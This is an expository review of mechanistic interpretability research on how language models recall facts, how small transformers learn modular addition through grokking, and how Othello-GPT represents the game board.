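Geva and colleagues traced how information moves through GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 questions per model that the model answered correctly. They blocked the final position from attending to chosen earlier positions over a window of layers and measured how much the probability of the answer fell. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words cut it by 35 to 45%, with the largest drop at earlier layers. So the final position receives the relation, such as "is in the country of", before it receives the relevant information from the subject.

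They then described three stages. In the first, early MLP layers add related information to the model's representation of the subject. Applying the logit lens to the last token of "Iron Man" gives "Marvel", "Ultron", "Tony" and "Stark". The researchers took the top 50 tokens for each subject, left out common words, and measured the share that appear in Wikipedia passages about it. This share rose to nearly half in the upper layers. Switching off early MLP layers in GPT-2 reduced the share by about 88%, while switching off attention layers reduced it by under 30%.

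In the second stage, the relation reaches the final position. In the third, attention heads use it to extract the right attribute from the enriched subject. For 68.2% of questions in GPT-2, the model's eventual answer was the top token in the output of at least one attention layer. These layers had to select the answer, because its average rank in the subject's representation was about 1,000. In about 30% of these extractions, the weights of some head also linked the subject's tokens directly to the answer, so MLPs are not the only place a model stores facts.

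This looks a lot like an algorithm that collects information about the subject, receives the request, and returns the matching item, whatever the subject and relation. But nearly a third of the questions showed no visible extraction, and a head that promotes the right token may be only one of many components doing so.

### Four partial answers to one question

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, examined the last stage more closely and found less selection than the three-stage account implies. They wrote 106 prompts covering 10 relations, such as a landmark's country, an athlete's sport and a food's main nutrient, and studied them mainly in Pythia-2.8b. They kept only prompts where the model ranked the right answer among its top ten tokens, usually first.

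They used direct logit attribution, which multiplies one component's output by the network's final matrix to find how much it adds to each token's logit. An attention head's output is a weighted sum over earlier positions, so they could split each head's contribution into a part from the subject's tokens and a part from the relation's tokens. Averaging over all prompts for one relation, they called a head a subject head if more than ten times as much came from the subject as from the relation, a relation head if the reverse was true, and a mixed head otherwise.

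**Subject heads** promote attributes of the subject. When the subject is the Colosseum, three of them promote "Italy", "Italian" and "Rome". Each head specializes in a loose category. For example, the head that promotes athletes' sports also promotes "fight" for the Colosseum. Subject heads are largely unaffected by the question, so a sports head still promotes "basketball" when the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from.

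**Relation heads** promote answers of the right type. When a question asks for a country, they raise the logits of many countries by about the same amounts, whichever landmark the prompt names. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the top five relation heads with those from a prompt about a different athlete, average performance on sports questions did not fall.

**Mixed heads** draw on both the subject's tokens and the relation's tokens. One adds 0.96 to the logit of "Italy" from the Colosseum's tokens and 0.30 from the relation's tokens. Another adds 1.21 in total to "Rome" and 1.07 to "Italy", so on its own it would give the wrong answer.

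**MLP layers** at the final position also promote the right type of answer. When the prompt asks for the Eiffel Tower's country, the tokens they promote most include the beginnings of Niger, Burkina Faso and Estonia, and they don't promote France in particular.

The logits below are invented to show how the sum can give the right answer when most of its parts give wrong ones. The "Italy" column roughly follows the average shares that Chughtai and colleagues measured across their prompts: 18% for subject heads, 24% for relation heads, 27% for mixed heads and 30% for MLPs.

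| Contribution (illustrative) | Italy | Albania | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 1.8 | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| Relation heads | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Mixed heads | 2.7 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| MLP layers | 3.0 | 3.3 | 0.1 |
| Sum | 9.9 | 6.7 | 5.2 |

Only the mixed heads put Italy first, and only barely ahead of Rome. Subject heads alone would put Rome first, and relation heads or MLPs alone would put Albania first. Italy wins because it is the only candidate that every row supports. Its lead of 3.2 over Albania gives odds of about 25 to 1. Deleting any one row leaves Italy in front, but lowers its odds over the nearest rival to between about 4 to 1 and 12 to 1.

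In the real model, removing one kind of contribution did more damage than that. On country questions, the model typically gave the right answer a probability of about 60% (converted from the reported loss). Removing the MLPs' direct contribution lowered this to about 21%, and removing the relation heads' direct contribution lowered it to under 2%. The components' relative importance varied by relation, and on questions about nutrients, removing the relation heads' direct contribution increased the loss by only 11%. The researchers cut only each component's direct path to the output because later layers often compensate for a component removed by ordinary ablation.

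Chughtai and colleagues call this pattern additive. They suggest that networks tend to learn it because adding several shallow computations takes fewer sequential steps than doing one deep computation. The pattern fits the definition of a bag of heuristics well.

A procedure that adds up partial evidence can still be exact. In one of their toy examples, a network decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the logit for "true" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a fixed bias adds 1.5 to the logit for "false". "True" has the higher logit only when both tests pass, so the network is right for every whole number. The factual version is unreliable because its parts are not clean tests. A subject head can promote "Rome" strongly enough to outscore a country, even when the answer should be a country.

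Chughtai and colleagues disagree with Geva and colleagues mainly over whether the relation controls what the heads take from the subject. They found only a handful of heads whose attention to the subject depended on the question in an interpretable way, all of them for country attributes. So in Pythia-2.8b, the relation mostly adds its own votes for the answer. But their evidence comes from one main model and a small set of prompts with common, one-word answers, and they acknowledge that the category of mixed heads has no sharp boundary.

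Larger models may use more sequential steps, which would be closer to the three-stage account. In Pythia-6.9b, a relation head promoted basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham, because earlier heads had moved information about the player onto the relation's tokens. When the researchers blocked that movement, the head promoted the same sports for every player.

### Trying to explain the lookup neuron by neuron

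Neither account explains how MLP layers get from the tokens of a name to facts about the person. In *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from December 2023, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to explain this for one narrow task, recalling which sport an athlete plays. They reduced the problem to five MLP layers from a pretrained language model. The input was the sum of the vectors for the tokens in an athlete's name, and a linear probe could read the sport from the output vector. This reduced model was right 86% of the time on a filtered set of athletes.

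Even so, they could not work out how the neurons did it. They ruled out some simple hypotheses, but considered the ambitious version of the project mostly a failure. They had set out to explain how a network stores facts in superposition, where many facts share the same neurons, making it hard to match a fact to a single neuron. Factual recall also gives researchers few hypotheses to test about the middle layers, because there is no obvious intermediate quantity between "Michael Jordan" and "basketball". When a network adds numbers, by contrast, researchers can use a probe to test whether it computes the carry.

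### Could anything but lookup work?

No rule leads from the word "Colosseum" to Italy, so a network can only guess unless it has stored the connection. Finding that a model recalls facts through stored associations is therefore weak evidence about whether it tends to use heuristics rather than algorithms, since no algorithm could have replaced the stored facts. Arithmetic is a better test. A short procedure gives every sum, so a network that uses many narrow rules does so even though an algorithm exists.

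Facts have some pattern, so heuristics can help a little. A name may suggest a nationality, "Michael" suggests a man, and "Sydney Opera House" contains the name of its city. Chughtai and colleagues tried to avoid prompts where the answer was a property of the name's tokens or could be copied. A network could also store one fact by linking it to another it already stores, much as people use mnemonics. This would make storage more efficient, but the network would still have to store the link.

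An algorithm could select the answer by looking up the subject's record, finding the "country" field, and returning its contents. Pythia-2.8b instead appears to add votes for things associated with the Colosseum to votes for countries. This method works for any subject and relation the model knows, but it is less exact than reading a field. Factual recall is therefore evidence against algorithms only in this selection step, and the evidence from Pythia-6.9b suggests that even this step is partly sequential.

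### Stored but not recalled

If a model must gather enough evidence from stored associations to produce an answer, it could hold a fact and still fail to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found that this happens often. The study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions per fact and eight responses per question.

The study counted a fact as encoded if a model could usually supply it when given the original passage up to the point where the answer appears. It counted the fact as known only if the model was usually right on each of four questions without the passage. Two of these asked for the object, and two were reversed to ask for the subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the strongest models in the test, encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33% of them without first writing out intermediate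 text, or "thinking". Across models, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but couldn't recall directly.

Part of the gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. But the definitions don't easily explain the pattern of failures. For the strongest models, rare facts were only a few percentage points less likely than popular ones to be encoded, while the gap in recall often exceeded 25%. Models also did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones, but did equally well on both when they could choose from a list of answers.

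The circuit studies offer a plausible reason for this last result. Chughtai and colleagues traced a path from the subject's tokens to an attribute. Learning that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk club would strengthen the path from Oasis to the club, but not necessarily one from the club to Oasis. Calderon and colleagues measured only behaviour, so nobody has yet shown that this explains the failures in GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro.

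Failures of recall can also look like failures of reasoning. Wang, Chen and colleagues report in *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* that models sometimes answer reasoning questions through shortcut-like routes instead of using the relevant facts. Strengthening recall inside the network improved the models' reasoning, so they already had the facts they needed for at least some of the questions they got wrong. Questions that require chaining two facts are harder, because the model has to use the answer to the first lookup as the subject of the second.

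## Exact algorithms found in small networks, 2022 to 2026

Small networks that learn modular addition are the strongest evidence that training can produce an exact algorithm. To add two numbers modulo 113, you add them as usual and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. This short rule gives every answer, whereas a network has to store facts one by one.

### A delayed jump in accuracy

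In 2022, Power and colleagues reported that small transformers sometimes learn such tasks in two stages. The network soon gets every training example right but fails on unseen ones. Much later, its accuracy on unseen examples jumps to nearly 100%, a delayed jump known as grokking. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, recount that a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before a holiday. According to *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025), others soon observed grokking in simpler networks, though some researchers had suspected that it only happened in transformers.

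In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied what changes inside a network that groks. They trained a one-layer transformer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, on addition modulo 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, using all of those pairs at every step. They also applied weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if the training data keep pushing it up. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, but accuracy on the other pairs took about 10,000 steps to catch up.

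### Adding numbers by adding angles

The network had learned to add numbers in the way that hours add up on a clock face. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 10 sits at 300°, three hours are 90°, and 390° is the same position as 30°. For any modulus $P$, the algorithm has three steps:

1. The embedding matrix, which turns each token into a vector, places $a$ and $b$ on a circle at the angles $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$. The coordinates of $a$ are thus $(\cos\alpha, \sin\alpha)$, and those of $b$ are $(\cos\beta, \sin\beta)$. Here $w_k = 2\pi k/P$, and the frequency $k$ is the number of times the sequence from 0 to $P$ goes round the circle.
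2. The attention and MLP layers add the two angles using the standard identities:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

3. The output weights score every candidate answer $c$ by how closely its angle, $\gamma = w_k c$, matches that of the sum:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\sin\gamma$$

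For 10 + 3 modulo 12 with $k = 1$, the coordinates of 10 are (0.5, −0.87) and those of 3 are (0, 1). The identities give a cosine of 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and a sine of −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the coordinates of the point at 30°. The candidate 1 scores 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side of the circle, scores −1.

Multiplying two quantities is hard for a layer that mostly adds, but an attention head multiplies its values by its attention weights. In this network, the values and the weights both varied with the numbers in a wave-like pattern. Two of the four heads formed products this way, and the other two mainly amplified the coordinates.

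With 113 numbers on the circle, a single frequency scores the right answer only slightly higher than the next-best answers, so the network adds up the scores from five frequencies. The table shows these scores for 100 + 50, assuming equal weights (the real weights differ somewhat).

| Candidate | $k=14$ | $k=35$ | $k=41$ | $k=42$ | $k=52$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
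| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

All three candidates score almost the same at frequency 14. The correct answer scores 1 at every frequency, whatever numbers the network is adding, while every wrong answer scores lower at one or more frequencies. Among the wrong answers, 21 and 53 tie for the highest overall score.

### Evidence that the network uses the algorithm

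A Fourier transform splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues applied one to the embedding matrix, they found only six of the 56 possible frequencies in sizeable amounts, and later parts of the network used five of them. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation in activity. This structure would not be expected in a network that had stored a table of answers.

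A network can contain regular structure without using it, so the researchers also ran deletion experiments. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the network perform much worse, while deleting everything except the five reduced its loss by 70%. Removing the ten directions in the MLP's output that carry the sines and cosines of these frequencies raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

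The proposed algorithm alone did better than the whole network, whereas circuits found in language models usually account for only part of a behaviour. Four more networks with different random starting weights also learned the algorithm, each using three or four frequencies, though the frequencies differed between networks. Every other network in the study that trained with weight decay and generalized also learned it, including some with two layers.

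### How the circuit replaces memorization

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could look back through training and measure how far the network relied on them. Restricted loss is the loss when only those frequencies remain, and it falls as the general circuit improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the researchers remove those frequencies, and it stays low while the network is answering from memory. The two measures divide training into three phases:

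- **Memorization (up to step 1,400).** The network fits the training pairs without using the five frequencies.
- **Circuit formation (steps 1,400 to 9,400).** Excluded loss rises and restricted loss begins to fall, while accuracy on unseen pairs hardly changes. The network is answering the training pairs partly from memory and partly with the new circuit.
- **Cleanup (steps 9,400 to 14,000).** Weight decay removes the memorized solution, and accuracy on unseen pairs jumps.

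The sudden jump therefore comes at the end of a gradual change. The general circuit was forming for thousands of steps before test scores improved. But the measures that track its formation need the final frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues knew only because they had already analyzed the finished network. They could not predict when a network would grok.

The usual explanation for the switch is that memorizing takes more weight for each extra training pair, while the general circuit needs the same weight however many pairs there are, so with enough data weight decay favours the circuit. The results fit this well. Networks that saw 10% or 20% of the pairs never generalized within 40,000 steps, those that saw 30 to 50% grokked, and those that saw 60% or more generalized immediately. With a modulus of 53, which leaves fewer pairs to memorize, the network generalized only after the researchers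 increased weight decay fivefold.

Barez and colleagues credit Varma and colleagues with a 2023 version of this account and two successful predictions based on it. The first was that a network that has generalized will go back to memorizing if it continues training on too little data ("ungrokking"). The second was that a network trained on close to the critical amount of data will generalize only partly ("semi-grokking").

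Efficiency doesn't explain why training produces waves. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes how several frequencies compete within each neuron of a two-layer network. The winner depends on how strong each frequency was at the start and how well its phases lined up. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) criticizes earlier theories for assuming that waves are relevant before explaining how they arise. It derives the waves from statistics of the training data, which might let researchers predict a network's structure before training it.

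### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this procedure the clock algorithm and showed that similar networks can learn a different one, which they called the pizza algorithm. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59. When they fixed the attention weights so that heads could no longer multiply, the network used the pizza algorithm and still reached perfect accuracy.

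The pizza algorithm also places both numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. On a 12-hour clock, consider the pairs that add up to 2. The midpoint of 0 and 2 lies in the direction of 1, as does the midpoint of 11 and 3, while the midpoint of 6 and 8 lies in the direction of 7. All of these points are on the line through 1 and 7. Each possible sum has its own line, and the areas closest to each line look like slices of a pizza. The network identifies the slice, which requires only an absolute value, something that ordinary neurons compute easily. The resulting score for candidate $c$ is

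$$Q_{abc} = \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The clock's score is the second factor alone. The first factor shrinks to zero when $a$ and $b$ are on opposite sides of the circle. For example, 4 + 10 and 3 + 9 have different sums modulo 12, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the algorithm can't distinguish the two sums.

The network in the study avoided this problem by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. It got 32.8% of sums right with only its main circle and 91.4% with its first three. A single pizza circle behaves much like a heuristic, reliable for some pairs and nearly useless for others, and the network gets the exact answer by adding several together.

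Zhong and colleagues then varied the influence of the learned attention weights. The networks switched quite sharply from the pizza to the clock as attention grew stronger, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Some networks seemed to use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others.

Many networks fitted neither description. Among transformers that reached perfect accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer arranged their numbers in clean circles, as did 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers. The rest formed other shapes, such as lines and looping curves, which Zhong and colleagues left mostly unexplained. Their cutoff for a clean circle was strict, and a network that mixed two frequencies along one direction could fail it. Even so, perfect accuracy on a simple task did not guarantee that a network had learned the algorithm researchers had already found.

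### One abstract algorithm, or several?

The numbers used in modular addition form a group, a set whose members combine according to certain rules. The ways of reordering a list form another, since doing two reorderings in a row gives a third. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda argued in 2023 that networks solve all such tasks with a generalized clock, which represents each member as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. In 2024, Stander and colleagues analyzed networks trained on reorderings under the same conditions and found circuits based on cosets instead. A coset is a class of members that are equivalent in some respect. In addition modulo 6, 1 and 4 form a coset because both leave remainder 1 when divided by 3.

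McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, accept the coset result as a refutation of the generalized clock and use cosets to unify the clock and the pizza. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets you split a sum into easier ones. For example, 11 + 13 modulo 15 leaves remainder 0 when divided by 3 and remainder 4 when divided by 5, and the only such number below 15 is 9.

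A prime modulus such as 59 cannot be split into smaller factors, so McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use approximate cosets, groups of numbers that sit close together on a circle at a given frequency. Each neuron fires when the answer falls in a particular approximate coset and raises the scores of the answers in it. The combined contributions of neurons at several frequencies give one answer a clearly higher score than the rest.

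They tested this in MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. First-layer neurons nearly always fitted a simple formula, a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$. The theory also predicts that the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of the modulus, so doubling the modulus adds a roughly fixed number. This prediction held across a wide range of moduli.

The unification lost some precision. McCracken and colleagues first expected networks to learn the exact theorem whenever the modulus had suitable factors. Networks preferred frequencies that matched the factors, but they often learned only one of these alongside others that didn't match, so the researchers loosened the theory to cover both. Their template also doesn't specify how a network computes its approximate cosets, which is where the clock and the pizza differ. They suggest that the template applies to all groups, but they haven't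 tested the many groups between modular addition and reorderings.

Some of the same researchers later argued that even the lower-level difference is not real. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared the inputs to neurons in a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. For one frequency in each network, the inputs formed the same filled disc, as expected from adding two points on a circle. A true clock should produce only the rim. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

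I think this conclusion is narrower than it sounds, because it concerns the neurons' inputs, whereas Nanda and colleagues' strongest evidence concerns what the network does with the neurons' outputs. Both procedures end by scoring candidates with $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, so the ablations would support that final step under either account. The accounts disagree about where the network combines two separate angles into one.

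There may be no single correct level of detail for counting algorithms, since two networks can share a general strategy but differ in the specifics. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built transformers that use six hand-written procedures to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Their measure of similarity, based on the networks' internal activity, averaged 0.43 between different procedures that sort the list and 0.01 between sorting procedures and procedures that count the list's entries.

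The neurons that McCracken and colleagues describe are individually heuristics, but the whole network still counts as running an algorithm, because one short formula describes every neuron and their sum gives the right answer for every pair of inputs. So finding neurons that act as narrow rules is not enough to show that a network lacks an algorithm.

### Why the results were so clean

Several features of these experiments favoured a clean algorithm, and language-model pretraining lacks most of them. Each network had only one task, so nearly all of its neurons could serve one procedure, whereas a language model's neurons serve many tasks and arithmetic is a small part of its training text.

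Every pair of inputs modulo 113 was also equally likely to appear in training, and the researchers could check all 12,769 pairs afterwards. In ordinary text, 2 + 2 is far more common than 67 + 38, so a rule that handles only common sums removes much of the loss.

Nanda and colleagues' networks also needed weight decay, or some other pressure towards simpler solutions, to grok modular addition. Language models usually train with some weight decay, but typically less, and their loss never gets close to zero, so prediction errors keep changing the weights. In a small network that has memorized its data, further training mostly shrinks the weights. Barez and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues in which changing the size of the initial weights could also induce or eliminate grokking.

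The last condition is very long training on the same examples. The main network trained on its roughly 3,830 pairs 40,000 times, while a language model trains on most passages only a few times. But a network can learn a general method without this repetition, even though grokking requires it. Nanda and colleagues also trained a one-layer transformer to add five-digit numbers, drawing new random sums at every training step. Its loss on training and unseen sums fell together, in stages that matched the digits of the answer. When they limited the training data to 700 examples, the network grokked.

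Language models are closer to the first of these two setups, so the absence of a sudden jump would be weak evidence about whether they learn algorithms. When most sums are new, storing individual answers helps little, but a rule for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 still helps on many of them. Fresh data therefore discourages memorization but does little to make a network replace a set of useful narrow rules with one exact procedure.

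## A board found inside an Othello-playing transformer, 2022 to 2023

The board game Othello falls between modular addition and ordinary text as a test for neural networks. Its rules are exact, so researchers can check every prediction. A list of its moves also resembles text, with each move as a word and each game as a sentence, so a transformer can learn to predict the next move. Researchers used this setup to test whether a network that sees only the moves learns to represent the board.

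### How discs change colour

In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with two discs of each colour in the centre. Each new disc must trap a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of one or more opposing discs between itself and another disc of its own colour. All the trapped discs then flip to that colour. A player with no legal move passes, and whoever has more discs at the end wins.

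The square D4, for example, starts with a black disc. Black opens on E3, which traps the white disc on E4 against the black one on E5, so E4 turns black. White replies on D3, which traps D4 against the white disc on D5, so D4 turns white. Black then plays C4, which puts D4 between black discs on C4 and E4, so D4 turns black again.

D4 has changed colour twice although nobody played there. The second change was possible only because the opening move had turned E4 black. D4 now stays black even though the discs directly above and below it are white, because only a newly placed disc can trap others. So neither the latest move nor the neighbouring discs is enough to work out a square's colour. In general, you need to know the earlier moves and their order. Whether a square is empty is much easier to work out, because a square that someone has played on never becomes empty again.

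### A model trained on lists of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games made of random legal moves. It has 8 layers, 8 attention heads per layer, and a 512-dimensional residual stream. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) puts it at 25 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square that starts empty. The researchers gave the network no information about the board, such as that D4 is next to E4, or about there being two players. They trained it only to predict the next move, and the training did not favor good moves over bad ones.

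On games it had not seen, Othello-GPT's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for the same network before training. Li and colleagues tested whether memorization could explain this by training another copy on 20 million games that never began with C5, one of Black's four possible openings. Its error rate on the original test games was 0.02%. Some positions in those games may have appeared in training, since different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, but the sequences beginning with C5 had not.

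A version trained on about 112,000 championship games had a much higher error rate, 5.17%. Those games differ from the random ones in number and style, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters.

### Reading the board

To look for a board, Li and colleagues trained a probe for each of the 64 squares to classify it as black, white or empty from the residual stream at a chosen layer. Linear probes did poorly. Their error rate never fell below 20%, and they got 27 to 29% of squares wrong even on an untrained network. The researchers then tried a probe with one hidden layer, which is a small neural network itself:

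$$p(x) = \text{softmax}\big(W_1\,\text{ReLU}(W_2\,x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The error rate of this nonlinear probe fell to 1.7% at layer 7, compared with about 26% on the untrained network.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that she was sceptical of this result because a powerful enough probe could learn to reconstruct the board from a compressed list of moves. The same kind of probe did badly on the untrained network, whose activity also carries information about the moves, and this partly answers her objection. But training could have put the moves into a form that is easier for a probe to process without producing a representation of the board.

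### Changing the board

Li and colleagues therefore edited the board that the probe read. They chose a position, changed the colour of one disc to get a new board $B'$, and adjusted the residual stream by gradient descent until the probe reported $B'$:

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the probe's error when the right answer is $B'$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each step. The probe stays fixed while the network's activity changes. If the network uses the board, its predictions should now be the moves that are legal on $B'$.

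Editing one layer was not enough. In one example, the next layer restored the disc's original colour, presumably because it still had access to the original moves. The researchers got the best results by editing the last position at layer 4 and every later layer. Starting earlier altered layers where the model's representation of the board was still unreliable, and starting later left too few layers to work out the new legal moves.

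They scored each test by taking the network's top $N$ predictions, where $N$ is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counting the illegal moves included plus the legal moves missed. The average was 2.68 errors without an edit and 0.12 with one. Each wrong prediction counts as two errors because it also displaces a legal move, so at least 94% of the edited positions must have produced a perfect list.

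The edits worked equally well on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, averaging 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. This is the strongest of these results, because the network could not have memorized which moves follow boards it never saw in training. It must be able to work out legal moves from the state of the squares, even in unfamiliar positions.

### Mine and yours

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that linear probes had failed because they labelled discs as black or white. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, so it instead records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. Nanda had noticed a neuron that seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black one on E2 on odd moves, and to the opposite colours on even moves.

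Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy when squares were labeled "mine," "yours" and "empty," compared with 75.0% when they were labeled "black," "white" and "empty." An accuracy of 99.6% is about one wrong square in every four 64-square boards.

The labels matter because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let $m$ be +1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let $s$ be +1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. The disc is black when $m \times s = 1$ and white when $m \times s = -1$. No weighted sum of $m$ and $s$ gives that product, so a linear probe that can read both still can't recover the colour, but a probe with a hidden layer can. The poor linear scores are also about what you would get by knowing which squares are empty and guessing the colour of each disc. Roughly 53% of squares are empty on average, so this strategy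 would be right about 76% of the time.

The relative labels also suit the rules of the game. A move is legal for Black exactly when it would be legal for White with the colours swapped, so a network that uses "mine" and "yours" needs to learn the rule only once.

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own version of the network and also found that they could read the board linearly using relative labels, with up to 99.5% accuracy. Mitchell writes that she and some collaborators tried to disprove the linear result and failed.

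In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested how well the board can be predicted from where and when each player placed discs, ignoring every flip. This baseline got about 80% of squares right. The linear probe for black and white scored only 74.5%, so its accuracy is not evidence that the network computes flips. The linear probe for mine and yours scored 98.6%, closing about 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. That gap is the part of the board that depends on flips. A baseline that guessed some flips would score higher and reduce the 92% figure.

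### Edits with a single vector

A linear code makes it possible to edit the board by simple addition. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the current player's, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" vector for that square to the residual stream at each layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,p_{\text{mine}}$$

This worked as well as gradient descent. Adding the "empty" vector also erased a disc. The simpler method makes the interpretation more convincing, because gradient descent can search all possible changes to the model's activity for one that produces the desired result, while this edit follows one direction that the researchers had already identified.

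They also found a direction that marks discs flipped by the latest move. Subtracting it made the model's predictions match a board on which a disc had not flipped, though less reliably than the other edits.

| Edit | Average errors without it | Average errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Flip one disc by gradient descent (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| The same, ending in an unreachable board (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
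| Flip one disc by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| The same, after move 30 (Nanda and colleagues) | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| Subtract the "flipped" vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 1.69 | 0.49 |

### A board that a network does not always use

Hazineh and colleagues also trained smaller networks, some with only one layer. A network with one layer and one attention head chose legal moves 94.9% of the time. Linear probes read about 91% of squares correctly from one-layer networks, about the same as from the first layer of deeper ones. But editing that board did not change a one-layer network's moves as expected. One likely reason is that only the final matrix follows the layer. A move is legal if at least one of eight lines contains a run of opposing discs that ends in a disc of the player's own, and a single matrix can't check that condition. So a network can choose legal moves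 about 95% of the time without using the board that a probe finds in it.

A network with four layers and one head did use its board, much like the eight-layer network. In the eight-layer network, the edits worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits to the last two layers had no effect, although probes read the board from those layers almost perfectly. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network has already extracted the information it needs from the board by then.

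Nanda and colleagues found another sign that the network does not rely only on its internal board. They compared the first layer at which a probe read all 64 squares correctly with the first layer at which the logit lens gave all the legal moves. From about move 30, the legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the full board, increasingly so towards the end of the game. The pattern persisted when they required the probe to be correct only on the squares that make each move legal. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so the network may have a simpler method, such as checking whether an empty square has certain neighbours. Yet edits to the internal board still changed its predictions after move 30, as the table shows. The network may combine several methods, or make a quick guess in early layers and refine it later using the board.

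### What people concluded

Kenneth Li explained the result with a parable in *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, published in The Gradient. A crow outside a window hears two friends call out their Othello moves and starts calling out legal moves too. One friend finds that the crow has arranged seeds on the windowsill to match the board. When someone rearranges the seeds, the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new position. Li concluded that the network had built a world model and relied on it, but he made no claim about whether the crow understands the game.

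Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, went further in *Does AI Understand the World*, calling the work a "compelling demonstration that LLMs build world models". He was comfortable with the claim that language models understand the world to some extent. A forum post about the paper was titled *Large language models learn to represent the world*, although the network was small and had not been trained on any English text. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, still describes Othello-GPT as the best-known example.

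Whether the network has a world model depends partly on the definition. According to *MetaOthello* (2026), interpretability researchers have largely settled on a modest definition: an internal representation from which you can reconstruct the hidden state of the process that generated the data. Othello-GPT easily meets it. Reinforcement learning researchers often mean a model that predicts how each action changes the world, and a readable board doesn't show that the network has one. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the edits show the network learned a board that plays a role in prediction, but argues that calling it a world model doesn't by itself justify broader claims about understanding.

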